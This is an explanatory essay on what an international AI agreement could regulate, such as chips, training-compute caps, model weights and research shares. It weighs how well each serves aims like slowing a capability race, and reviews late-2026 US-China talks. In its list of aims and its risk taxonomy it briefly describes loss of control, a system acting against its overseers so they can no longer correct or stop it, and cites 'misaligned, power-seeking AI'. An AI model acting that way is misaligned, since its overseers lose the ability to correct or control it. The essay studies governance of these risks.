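# Matching What an AI Agreement Regulates to the Risk It Targets

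## What can an AI agreement regulate, and what might it be meant to prevent?

An international AI agreement is a set of commitments between states about how they and the companies under their laws build, hold and use artificial intelligence. Governments have signed several broad texts, such as the Council of Europe's Framework Convention of 2024, and researchers have drafted stricter ones. No state has yet accepted a binding international limit on the development of advanced AI.

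Arms control treaties limit things that inspectors can count, such as missiles, warheads or stocks of nuclear material. Inspectors can't count a piece of software's abilities in the same way, so an AI agreement would have to regulate chips, data centres, training runs, model weights, developers or research. Whatever the negotiators choose is the agreement's *regulated object*. Their choice should depend on what they hope to prevent, because a rule that keeps a model away from terrorists may do nothing to slow two governments racing each other to build a better one.

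### From the chip factory to the public

*Developers*, the companies or state bodies that train advanced models, need *AI chips*, processors specialised for training and running AI. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes (Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024, *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*). A treaty could set a *chip quota*, a limit on how many AI chips a party may make, hold or use. Because chips differ in power, negotiators could count in *H100-equivalents*, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The holders at this step are the equipment makers, the chipmakers and their customers.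 Emery‑Xu and colleagues suggest tracking chips each time they change hands between factory and data centre.

A data centre is a building with enough electricity and cooling to run many thousands of chips together. Its owner may be the developer, a government or a cloud company that rents out *compute*, the computing power used to train or run AI. A treaty could regulate where the facility stands, how large it is and who may use it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before it trains a highly capable model, and the owner of the data centre checks the notice before granting access. Such a scheme does not cover *undeclared compute*, which is AI chips that monitors don't know exist.

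The developer carries out a *training run*, the computation that produces a model or changes its weights, inside the data centre. Engineers measure the size of a run in *FLOP*, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. According to the Board's figures, that number has roughly doubled every six months for a decade in the most capable models. A *training-compute cap* would ban runs above a stated number of FLOP. Milder rules already use FLOP thresholds. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) explains that the EU's AI Act classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as models "with systemic risk".

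The training run produces a file of numbers, the *model weights*, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Unlike a chip, weights can be shared or stolen while the original holder still has them. The developer holds them first, but later holders may include a cloud partner, a foreign intelligence service or anyone with an internet connection.

Some time usually passes between training a model and launching it, during which the developer's own staff use it, for instance to write software or to help with research on its successor. Running a trained model to get answers or actions is called *inference*. A treaty could regulate inference before launch by limiting what a company may do with an unreleased model, though few outsiders could see whether the company complied. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes employees at Anthropic and OpenAI who reportedly fear that internal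 models are becoming too powerful to launch safely.

A developer can release a model to the public in two ways. It can keep the weights and let customers send requests over the internet, so that it can still refuse a user or withdraw the model. Or it can publish the weights, which it cannot take back. Chinese companies currently do both. Thorbecke reports that Zhipu released the weights of its GLM 5.3 in stages after security reviews, while Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its latest model closed. Many more people matter at this step, because far more can run a frontier system than can build one. In 2024 Emery‑Xu and colleagues put the computing cost of building such a system at around $100 million and the cost of using one at as little as a few cents a time.

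Developers and research are involved at every step of the sequence. A rule on developers could require a licence, a security standard or regular audits of how the company makes decisions. Such rules have a practical advantage, since companies answer to courts in a way that states do not, and even countries with little AI industry can impose billion-dollar fines on a multinational. Research means the algorithms, the ideas and the people who have them. Emery‑Xu and colleagues doubt that anyone could police algorithms well, because many people have the skill to produce them, determined actors can steal them, and software resembles speech closely enough to raise constitutional problems in the United States. But they list the migration of top researchers and the sharing of the newest algorithms as points where governments might intervene.

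### Four aims and how each harm comes about

Four aims recur in arguments for an agreement. Each rests on a short causal story.

- Slowing a capability race: developers or states that fear being overtaken cut back on safety work to move faster, until one of them builds or deploys a system that nobody has made safe.
- Preventing *misuse*, deliberate harm done by people with the help of AI, by non-state actors: a terrorist or criminal group gets hold of a capable model and with its help makes a weapon or mounts a cyberattack that it could not have managed alone.
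- Limiting *proliferation*, the spread of advanced AI or the means to build it to further states: a *non-party*, a state that has not joined the agreement, acquires the chips, weights or knowledge and uses them against its rivals or without the safeguards that the parties accepted.
- Preventing *loss of control*: a developer trains a system that acts against its overseers' wishes, and they find that they can no longer correct or stop it.

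Officials on both sides of the Pacific are paying attention to the risk of misuse. A text from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy describes a growing worry that small groups or even individuals could gain abilities once confined to advanced state laboratories.

Emery‑Xu and colleagues sort the risks of AI by how they arise. Accidents are unintended consequences of developing or deploying the technology. Misuse comes from malevolent actors. Structural risks arise when a technology changes people's surroundings or incentives in ways that can lead to harm, even if nobody makes a mistake or intends the harm. Their table of future risks lists "misaligned, power-seeking AI" as an accident, AI-enabled bioweapons as misuse, and a greater danger of war as structural.

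Under this scheme, loss of control is an accident, terrorism with AI is misuse, and a capability race is a structural problem. The spread of AI to non-parties does not fit neatly into any of these categories, because it only changes who holds the technology. Harm comes afterwards, if the new holder has an accident, attacks someone or starts a race of its own. How much an agreement should sacrifice for preventing this spread therefore depends on what its members expect non-parties to do.

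The harms also arise at different stages of a technology's life, which Emery‑Xu and colleagues divide into development, proliferation and deployment. Loss of control can begin during development, before anyone outside the company has used the model. A terrorist group can misuse a model only after obtaining the weights or getting access to a running copy, which happens through proliferation or deployment. Race pressure builds during development, because each side reacts to what it believes the other is training, whether or not either releases anything. A rule about public release can therefore help against misuse while barely affecting the race.

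Emery‑Xu and colleagues observe that people who fear AI most tend to want rules at the development stage, while people who rate its benefits higher prefer to govern only deployment. Intervening early leaves more chances to catch a problem later, but it also inhibits more harmless work. Disagreements about what to regulate therefore often reflect disagreements about which dangers are real.

Treaty drafters have concentrated on accidents and misuse. When Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals published since 2023, they considered only the risks of malicious use and malfunction, including loss of control. They left out labour markets and global inequality because they judged that the proposals did not directly apply to these issues. They treat racing as a reason to have an agreement at all, since without cooperation, competition between states could lead them to neglect safety.

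### Four tests for a regulated object

An object suits an aim if a rule about it would interrupt the causal story. Four questions help to judge that.

Regulating an object can prevent a harm only if the harm depends on that object. Emery‑Xu and colleagues describe how researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company in North Carolina, used AI to search for toxic molecules. Within hours they had 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and many compounds that the software predicted to be far deadlier. The search didn't need a giant training run, so a cap on training compute would not have stopped it. But a frontier model that escapes its overseers must first be produced by a large training run, at least with present methods.

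A rule may not reach every actor who could cause the harm, because governments sometimes exempt themselves. Emery‑Xu and colleagues give the example of national bans on biological and chemical weapons research that exempt state programmes working on countermeasures. An AI rule written that way would bind companies but not a military laboratory. How widely a rule must apply depends on its aim. An agreement between two states might be enough to slow a race between them, but one meant to prevent misuse could fail if a single copy of a dangerous model is left uncontrolled.

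Whether a rule can prevent a harm depends partly on when it applies. A duty to report incidents applies after the harm. A safety test before public release comes in time if the danger is a criminal customer, but too late if the harm starts while the developer is using the model internally. Applying the rule earlier raises a problem that scholars call the Collingridge dilemma. Legislators who regulate a technology early don't yet know its risks and may write the wrong rule, but if they wait, people less willing to obey a rule may already have the technology.

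One question is whether actors can substitute something else for what a rule restricts. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that a developer restricted at home can rent a data centre abroad. A developer can also find better algorithms and reach the same ability with fewer operations. It can add compute after the initial training, and Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether a threshold should count this compute. It can also use *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another, which passes on part of the older model's ability. A rule may do well on the other three questions and still fail on this one, sometimes only after several years.

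### Why the object is nearly always a proxy

Negotiators would regulate chips and model weights, which harm nobody by themselves, because they stand in for a danger that inspectors cannot measure. Drink-driving law similarly aims to prevent crashes by impaired drivers, but it limits blood alcohol because police can test for that at the roadside. The test misses exhausted drivers, who may still kill someone, and catches drivers slightly over the limit, who usually get home safely. Legislators accept both errors because no roadside instrument measures fitness to drive.

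No instrument measures how dangerous a model is. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that many properties of frontier models are difficult to verify directly, even for the people who built them. Compute has clear advantages for *verification*, which means checking that a party keeps its commitments without having to take its word. Large clusters of chips are physical objects that are hard to hide and that inspectors can count. Few companies have them, and their owners can deny others access.

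Training compute is weaker on *risk relevance*, meaning how closely changes in the regulated object track changes in the danger. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, and a more capable model tends to be riskier, but exceptions accumulate. Scholefield and colleagues therefore describe a compute threshold as an "initial filter" that picks out models for closer examination. The thresholds in the drafts they reviewed start at anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range, which suggests that the number is only loosely tied to any particular danger. A threshold also becomes outdated as algorithms improve, because developers need less compute for the same result. One pair of researchers cited in the review would revise it as often as every couple of months.

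A model's test scores are more relevant to risk than a count of operations, but they are still a proxy, and there is more room for dispute about what they mean. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti's observation that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may be able to answer questions about biology without being able to help a novice make a bioweapon. Small changes in a test's wording can also alter a model's score, and the UK's AI Security Institute has said that such evaluations cannot at present certify a system as safe.

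### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* still counted this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, notes that official talks lapsed for more than two years, although Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to begin a new dialogue. Before its first meeting, the consultant Paul Triolo, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, expected the two sides to try to agree on basic terms, "like what defines a frontier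 AI model". A shared definition would have been a first step towards deciding what an agreement would regulate, but the governments have not announced one.

At the talks in New York on 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each government alert the other to AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, he described this as a communication channel, not a treaty, and the US trade representative said the talks excluded export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. During Xi's state visit a few days later, both governments agreed to set up the channel and continue the dialogue. Washington calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing calls it the "AI Dialogue", according to the official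 texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

Washington has not adopted slowing the AI race as an aim. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After meeting Xi again in Shenzhen in November, he told reporters that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. China's official account of the talks, which Thorbecke quotes, commits the two countries to keeping AI "always under human control". Bessent went a little further, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed to involve humans in any military decision that uses AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters, 2026). In the same interview, he said that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead.

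The understandings so far between the United States and China concern incidents and military use. An incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, and a promise to involve humans in military decisions would be very hard to verify from outside. The two governments have more in common on what they want to prevent than on what to regulate. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in September, lists loss of control among the risks, but as of early December 2026 the two governments have not agreed on a chip count, a FLOP threshold or a class of models to regulate. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists open-source models, Chinese access to American models and how the dialogue relates to chip export controls among the issues the talks need to address.

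## Do caps on training runs and chips slow a capability race?

Both sides in a capability race might prefer to go slower, but a side that slows alone gives up its position and still has to live with whatever its rival builds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but enforced the pause on nobody else, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

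A government with a long lead has more freedom to regulate AI without an international agreement. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that if export controls and tight security around model weights preserved the American lead, the United States could govern frontier development through domestic law, at least for a while. A six-month lead leaves little time for that. Companies face the same problem with each other, so Aguirre (2025), in *How to not build AGI*, argues that governments would have to stop the companies and then make agreements to stop themselves. Such an agreement slows the race only if each side can see that the other has slowed and neither can get ahead by another route.

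### What a cap limits and what a quota limits

A training-compute cap and a chip quota both restrict compute, but at different points in the same calculation:

run size = chips × operations per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds

Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100-equivalents, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and keeps them at 40% of peak speed for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The run comes to

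100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

These inputs are realistic but a little generous. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use almost the same peak speed, 9.89 × 10¹⁴, for 16-bit arithmetic on a close relative of the H100, but assume that developers achieve only 15–35% of it during the main part of training. An H100 is about twice as fast with less precise 8-bit arithmetic, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses that speed to convert other chips into H100-equivalents. A treaty would have to specify the kind of arithmetic, since the choice changes the result by a factor of two.

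The number of chips is realistic too. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough for 17 runs like the one above at once.

A cap limits only the total compute used in a single training run. If the parties banned runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer in the example could not carry out its large run, but in the same 100 days it could complete 34 runs at the limit. It could also use the chips for experiments or to serve customers. A quota limits the number of chips a developer has. If the parties halved the developer's allowance to 50,000, it could still complete the original run in 200 days, but it would have no chips left for anything else during that time. A quota therefore limits training, experiments and inference together.

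The two rules would also affect the race differently. A cap that both sides trust removes one reason to hurry, because neither has to fear that the other is training something far larger. They can still compete on everything the cap leaves out. Under a quota, both sides still have a reason to reach the next, larger model first, but they approach it more slowly. A developer short of chips might even take them away from safety research, which is the behaviour that makes a race dangerous.

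### Why a fixed cap permits more each year

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, a trend they call *algorithmic progress*, although much of it may come from better training data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures both how far the compute needed for a fixed ability falls and how much ability rises at a fixed amount of compute. If the compute needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years a cap of *C* permits abilities that would have required *C* × *rᵗ* when the agreement was signed.

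If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year, then after four years a developer under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP could train a model that would have taken 3⁴ = 81 times as much compute at signing, or 8.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To hold developers to the original level of ability, the parties would have to lower the cap to about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP by then.

The threefold figure comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 analysed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They used a formula that predicts how well a model guesses text from its size and the amount of its training data. They let each unit of size and data count for more each year, and looked for the rate of growth that best fitted the models' actual performance. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports their finding that the compute needed for a given performance halved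 every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The compute needed therefore fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which others round to three. Over four years, the interval implies that this trend would in effect weaken a fixed cap by a factor of anywhere from 10 to 1,600.

Later estimates have widened the range. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence and also employs Scher and his co-authors. For a given test score, it draws a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that score with the least compute so far. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and 60-fold a year on a weighted average.

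Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), also by Ho, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. At the low end, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds only 1.6-fold a year when the researchers hold data and model size fixed. The table applies each rate to a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | What the cap permits after four years, in FLOP at signing |
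|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | 1.6-fold | 6.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Ho and colleagues, rounded | 3-fold | 8.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 10²⁸ |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 6.6 × 10²⁸ |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 1.3 × 10³¹ |

The lower rows extrapolate a long way from short trends. On the assumptions used above, OpenAI's entire stock of chips at the end of 2025 would have taken more than five months to complete a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP. The estimates also measure different things, since the lowest leaves out better data and the highest include *post-training*, the further training a model gets after it has learned from a large body of text.

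All of these estimates rest on thin evidence, because companies rarely publish how much compute they used and sometimes train models to do well on the tests. Ho concedes that his 2024 method wrongly treated all developers as equally good at any given time, and that correcting this could make the rate as much as nine times slower. Tadepalli's pooled estimate from October 2026, about 2.5-fold a year, still leaves the rate uncertain, since it mainly concerns the cost of running models and has a range of 1.5 to 7.5.

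A rough calculation shows how much a cap might slow progress. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that the largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. Combined with threefold yearly algorithmic progress, that gives a twelvefold yearly gain in *effective compute*, meaning compute adjusted for better methods. A cap would stop the fourfold growth but not the algorithmic progress. On a logarithmic scale, which suits quantities that multiply, developers would keep about 44% of their former pace. If algorithmic progress is tenfold a year, they would keep more than 60%.

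This calculation assumes that algorithmic progress would continue unchanged under the cap. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives some reason to think that much of it would. Barnett, also at MIRI, catalogued 36 innovations behind two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute the original researchers used for each. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from experiments on a single machine with eight chips. Even a limit of eight H100s, or of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2, would have allowed about half of the innovations.

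Barnett counted only the experiments in published papers, so the true totals, including failures, were higher. The compute used for a typical innovation has also grown about 2.5-fold a year, and Barnett expects that by 2028 the median innovation could need around 1,000 H100s. A strict limit might then slow research more than it would have in the past.

Evidence also suggests that algorithmic progress depends on large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes. Researchers replaced an older type of network with the transformer and found a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes help large runs more than small ones. Epoch AI reports one comparison from the same work in which the transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and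 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Developers confined to smaller runs would gain less from such innovations, so a cap would weaken more slowly than the threefold figure suggests.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes two possible outcomes of a lasting limit on compute. Capabilities might stagnate, or developers might learn to make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. The evidence points somewhat against stagnation. The finding about scale depends on extrapolating from experiments of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP to 10²³, and Epoch AI observes that capabilities improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute. But no leading developer has had to work under a cap for years.

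### Where developers' compute goes

A cap on training runs directly limits only the largest runs, which use a small part of a developer's compute. Denain and Wu found that the final training runs behind released models accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their total spending in stock market filings. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. Final runs probably make up a somewhat higher share of actual computing operations than of spending, because researchers tend to use chips less efficiently in experiments.

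Inference also takes a large part of AI companies' compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and training that year and $2.7 billion on inference, according to figures Epoch AI compiled from press reports. Under a cap on training runs, both companies could have continued most of this work. The research would have lost some of its purpose, though, because companies run many small experiments to prepare for one large run.

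A developer can also improve a model through post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains how OpenAI made GPT-5 better than GPT-4.5 with what was probably less compute. New methods of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries tasks and receives a reward for success, had taught models to reason at length before answering. With these methods, a developer that would have spent $200 million on initial training and $2 million on post-training could cut the initial training to $20 million and get the same performance. A compute cap set just below GPT-4.5's level would not have prevented GPT-5's release.

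These savings don't continue indefinitely. A cap on total training compute would also count post-training, and Epoch AI expected post-training compute to grow so fast that developers would soon have to return to larger runs. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel reported in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that the leading companies were concentrating on adding compute for reinforcement learning. Post-training therefore makes a cap less restrictive than it looks at signing, but the cap still limits developers.

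Inference is a more serious problem for caps, because a developer can get better results from a finished model by using more compute to run it, without more training. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) suggests as a rule of thumb that ten times as much inference helps about as much as five times as much training (0.7 of an order of magnitude). A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference might then perform like one trained with almost 10²⁷. The user pays for that inference with every task, so few people would use it for everyday questions, but a government in a race might need it only for a few important tasks, such as designing the next model.

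The main limitation, according to Ord, is that many methods reach a plateau beyond which further inference adds nothing, and researchers need time to find better ones. But companies were already raising these plateaus quickly when Ord wrote. OpenAI had shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model.

Treaty drafters could try to include inference in the threshold. The rule would then depend on how somebody uses a model as well as on the model itself, which Ord expects would make it much harder to define and enforce. *Beyond Training*, a September 2026 review of the European, American and British rules, found that every existing threshold regime counts training compute and that none attaches a duty to inference.

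The same review lists other ways to stay below a threshold while reaching frontier capabilities. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing ones or enlarge a model it already has. A treaty could count all the compute that went into the earlier models a new one was built from, but drafters would still have to decide what to do about distillation. In one early example that Epoch AI cites, researchers preserved 97% of a language model's capabilities in a smaller one using 3% of the original compute. If the treaty lets parties keep running the models they had before signing, they can distill those models into new ones that comply with the cap.

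A chip quota covers all of these activities, since each needs chips. Its weakness is that the same chips produce more as software improves. Tadepalli modelled a world in which the numbers of chips and human researchers stay fixed while AI systems take over more and more research. In this model, progress accelerates without limit if the systems learn to do new research tasks quickly enough and the amount of work they do per chip also grows quickly enough.

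Both conditions held in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns against treating this figure as a probability, because the simulations draw on noisy data from past AI development. The model also leaves out any shortage of chips for training and experiments, and a quota would worsen that shortage. Still, a fixed stock of chips would not guarantee slow progress once AI systems do much of the research.

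### How early monitors could see a large run

Defenders of caps reply that a very large run needs a cluster too big to hide easily, so inspectors can look for the hardware, power supply and purchases before the run finishes. The example run above would take 1,000 days on 10,000 chips. A developer that wants to finish sooner needs a bigger site, which is easier to notice.

Scher and Thiergart describe how inspectors could check a known site. The operator keeps a register of what every chip does, and inspectors verify enough entries for the operator to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. A government would learn of a violation, or at least of a suspicious gap, while its rival was still training. A state that expects this early warning has less reason to cheat first.

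This reply is stronger for high caps than for low ones. At the speed assumed above, a cluster of 100,000 chips reaches 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours, and a cluster of 1,000 chips does so in 29 days. Inspectors who visit a large data centre every few months could miss dozens of such runs, so a low cap requires constant monitoring of every large site. Scher and Thiergart add that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could work together on one run, and that most methods for checking what chips are doing still need years of development.

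Defenders of caps have a similar answer on inference. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, accepts that longer thinking could make permitted models dangerous, but notes that if this takes a lot of compute, it may be feasible only on large clusters that the agreement already monitors. Inspectors would then have to watch for heavy inference as well as training, which they could do at the same sites, but the agreement would no longer be a simple cap on training.

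### From a global cap to limits on chips

In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty around a global compute cap. It would ban civilian and military AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and impose safety regulation on those between 10²¹ and 10²⁴. It also commits the parties to negotiate an end to any AI arms race. Miotti and Wasil recognised that a dangerous system would need less compute over time, so their draft requires the parties to review the ban's threshold at least once a year and lets a future international agency adjust it. A party could leave six months after giving notice.

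An annual review keeps up with algorithmic progress only if the parties agree to lower the threshold each time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the parties would have to cut the threshold by two thirds every year, while companies on both sides asked for an exemption. They would also have to regulate smaller and smaller clusters. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of peak speed need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. After four years of threefold annual progress, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 22 days.

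Current versions of the idea keep the cap but add other controls. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires monitoring of data centres and restricts research. Barnett's 2026 plan builds on that draft. Barnett argues that without some limits on research, governments could not restrain AI for more than a few months.

In the 2025 work on innovations, Barnett considers two ways to limit the computing power available to individual researchers or developers. One is a budget of operations per period, for instance 10²¹ FLOP a month, which is roughly what a single H100 can do in that time. Because the budget covers the total across all runs, it also limits developers who do many small runs, which a cap on single runs would miss. The other is a limit on the hardware that somebody may own or use, for instance five H100s. This is easier to check because inspectors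 only have to find the chips, but it doesn't limit how long the owner can run them.

Aguirre would build the limits into the chips. A chip could perform a licensed amount of training or inference and then stop until a regulator renewed its permission. It could also be restricted to connecting with chips on an approved list, which would keep clusters below a chosen size. These controls could enforce a quota on total use without inspectors counting by hand, provided that governments trusted the security of each other's chips. Scher and colleagues propose a simpler rule that nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. This rule doesn't limit how many chips a country may have, so on its own it would not slow a state that keeps all its chips in monitored facilities.

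A quota for a whole country would have to be very tight before it affected frontier developers. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, published in May 2026, most of the world's AI compute probably goes to other purposes. Meta, for example, uses a large share of its chips to recommend posts and advertisements. A government under a national quota could therefore move chips from advertising to training and continue the race at the same speed. A separate quota for each developer would prevent that, but the parties would have to know who is using which chips, including those that OpenAI and Anthropic rent from cloud companies. Either kind of quota would have to count chips in H100-equivalents, since one of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips is equivalent to about two and a half H100s.

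A production cap would limit how many new chips factories may make. Scher and colleagues, and Barnett, would track each new chip into a monitored data centre but would not limit output. A cap would be comparatively easy to enforce while so few factories can make advanced chips, and it would slow the growth in computing power that has driven recent progress. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. But Nvidia alone had sold the equivalent of more than 13 million H100s by the end of 2025, and a production cap would leave all of them in use. It would also preserve the advantage of whichever country had bought the most before signing, so Beijing would have little reason to accept it without a limit on existing American chips. If an agreement capped training but not production, each side could keep stockpiling chips for the day the agreement ends.

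## Can an agreement slow AI research directly?

A cap on training runs leaves developers free to look for better methods, and AI systems do a growing share of that work. They write code and run experiments, and they have begun to help choose which experiments to run. If each model gives more help than the last in building a better one, progress could accelerate without larger training runs. Researchers call this *recursive self-improvement*. Several proposals from 2026 try to slow it by regulating the research that produces better models.

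In July 2026, employees of the frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. According to IFP, an American think tank, the letter has more than 1,300 signatories and rests on three claims: companies are close to fully automating their research, this would pose serious risks, and governments should therefore be able to slow it down. The letter doesn't say what rules governments should use. IFP suggests that they decide in advance which kinds of automated research are too dangerous. If a company then did that research, governments would push it to move people and compute into other work, such as serving customers or making the research safer.

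### How much AI speeds up AI research

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores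 were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

A faster pace doesn't by itself show that AI is the cause. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Governments would face the same difficulty under an agreement, since proof of how fast a rival's research is moving may also show how to match it.

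Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own work, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily, and a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. When one new model scored above the trend, the company credited more compute and organisational investment. A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

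The two findings may both be right, since they concern different companies and different indices. AI can also write a lot of code without speeding up research much if researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments. Public evidence from the summer showed little acceleration. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined long-running efforts to train a small language model and an image classifier more efficiently. Language models had helped set some of the records, but the pace of improvement had not clearly changed. IFP adds that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August. Most of the evidence for a speed-up therefore comes from inside one company, but it is newer and more detailed than the public evidence.

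The pace of research matters a great deal in a capability race. If it doubles, a six-month lead equals a year of progress at the old rate, and a government that secretly continues its research makes twice as much progress before anyone finds out.

### Shares of a developer's compute

An agreement could slow AI research by making developers use their chips for something else. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes requiring a frontier company to use at least 70% of its compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for improving its models, including all training, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

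Suppose a developer has a million H100-equivalents and, like OpenAI in 2025, uses half of them for research. The rule would cut its capability research from as many as 500,000 H100-equivalents to 50,000. But if the developer's total compute then quadrupled every year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, 5% of the total would reach 500,000 again after about 20 months. A fixed share therefore slows research for a limited time unless the parties also limit chips or keep tightening the shares. The AI Futures Project recommends that governments measure capabilities regularly and adjust the shares in response.

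Auditors would count chip-hours and check what the company used them for. Under the project's proposal, they would have roughly the access of a privileged employee, though interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* shows that a willing company can provide some of the necessary data. It reports how Anthropic allocates compute and how much of its research is done by AI. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its systems.

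The main loophole in the 70% rule is that a customer could be working for the developer. For example, an outside firm could rent the model, use it to produce training data and sell the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore bar companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' activity. A requirement to use all compute for outside customers would amount to a pause, but a company could still stockpile training data before the rule took effect, and its human researchers could keep making models cheaper to run.

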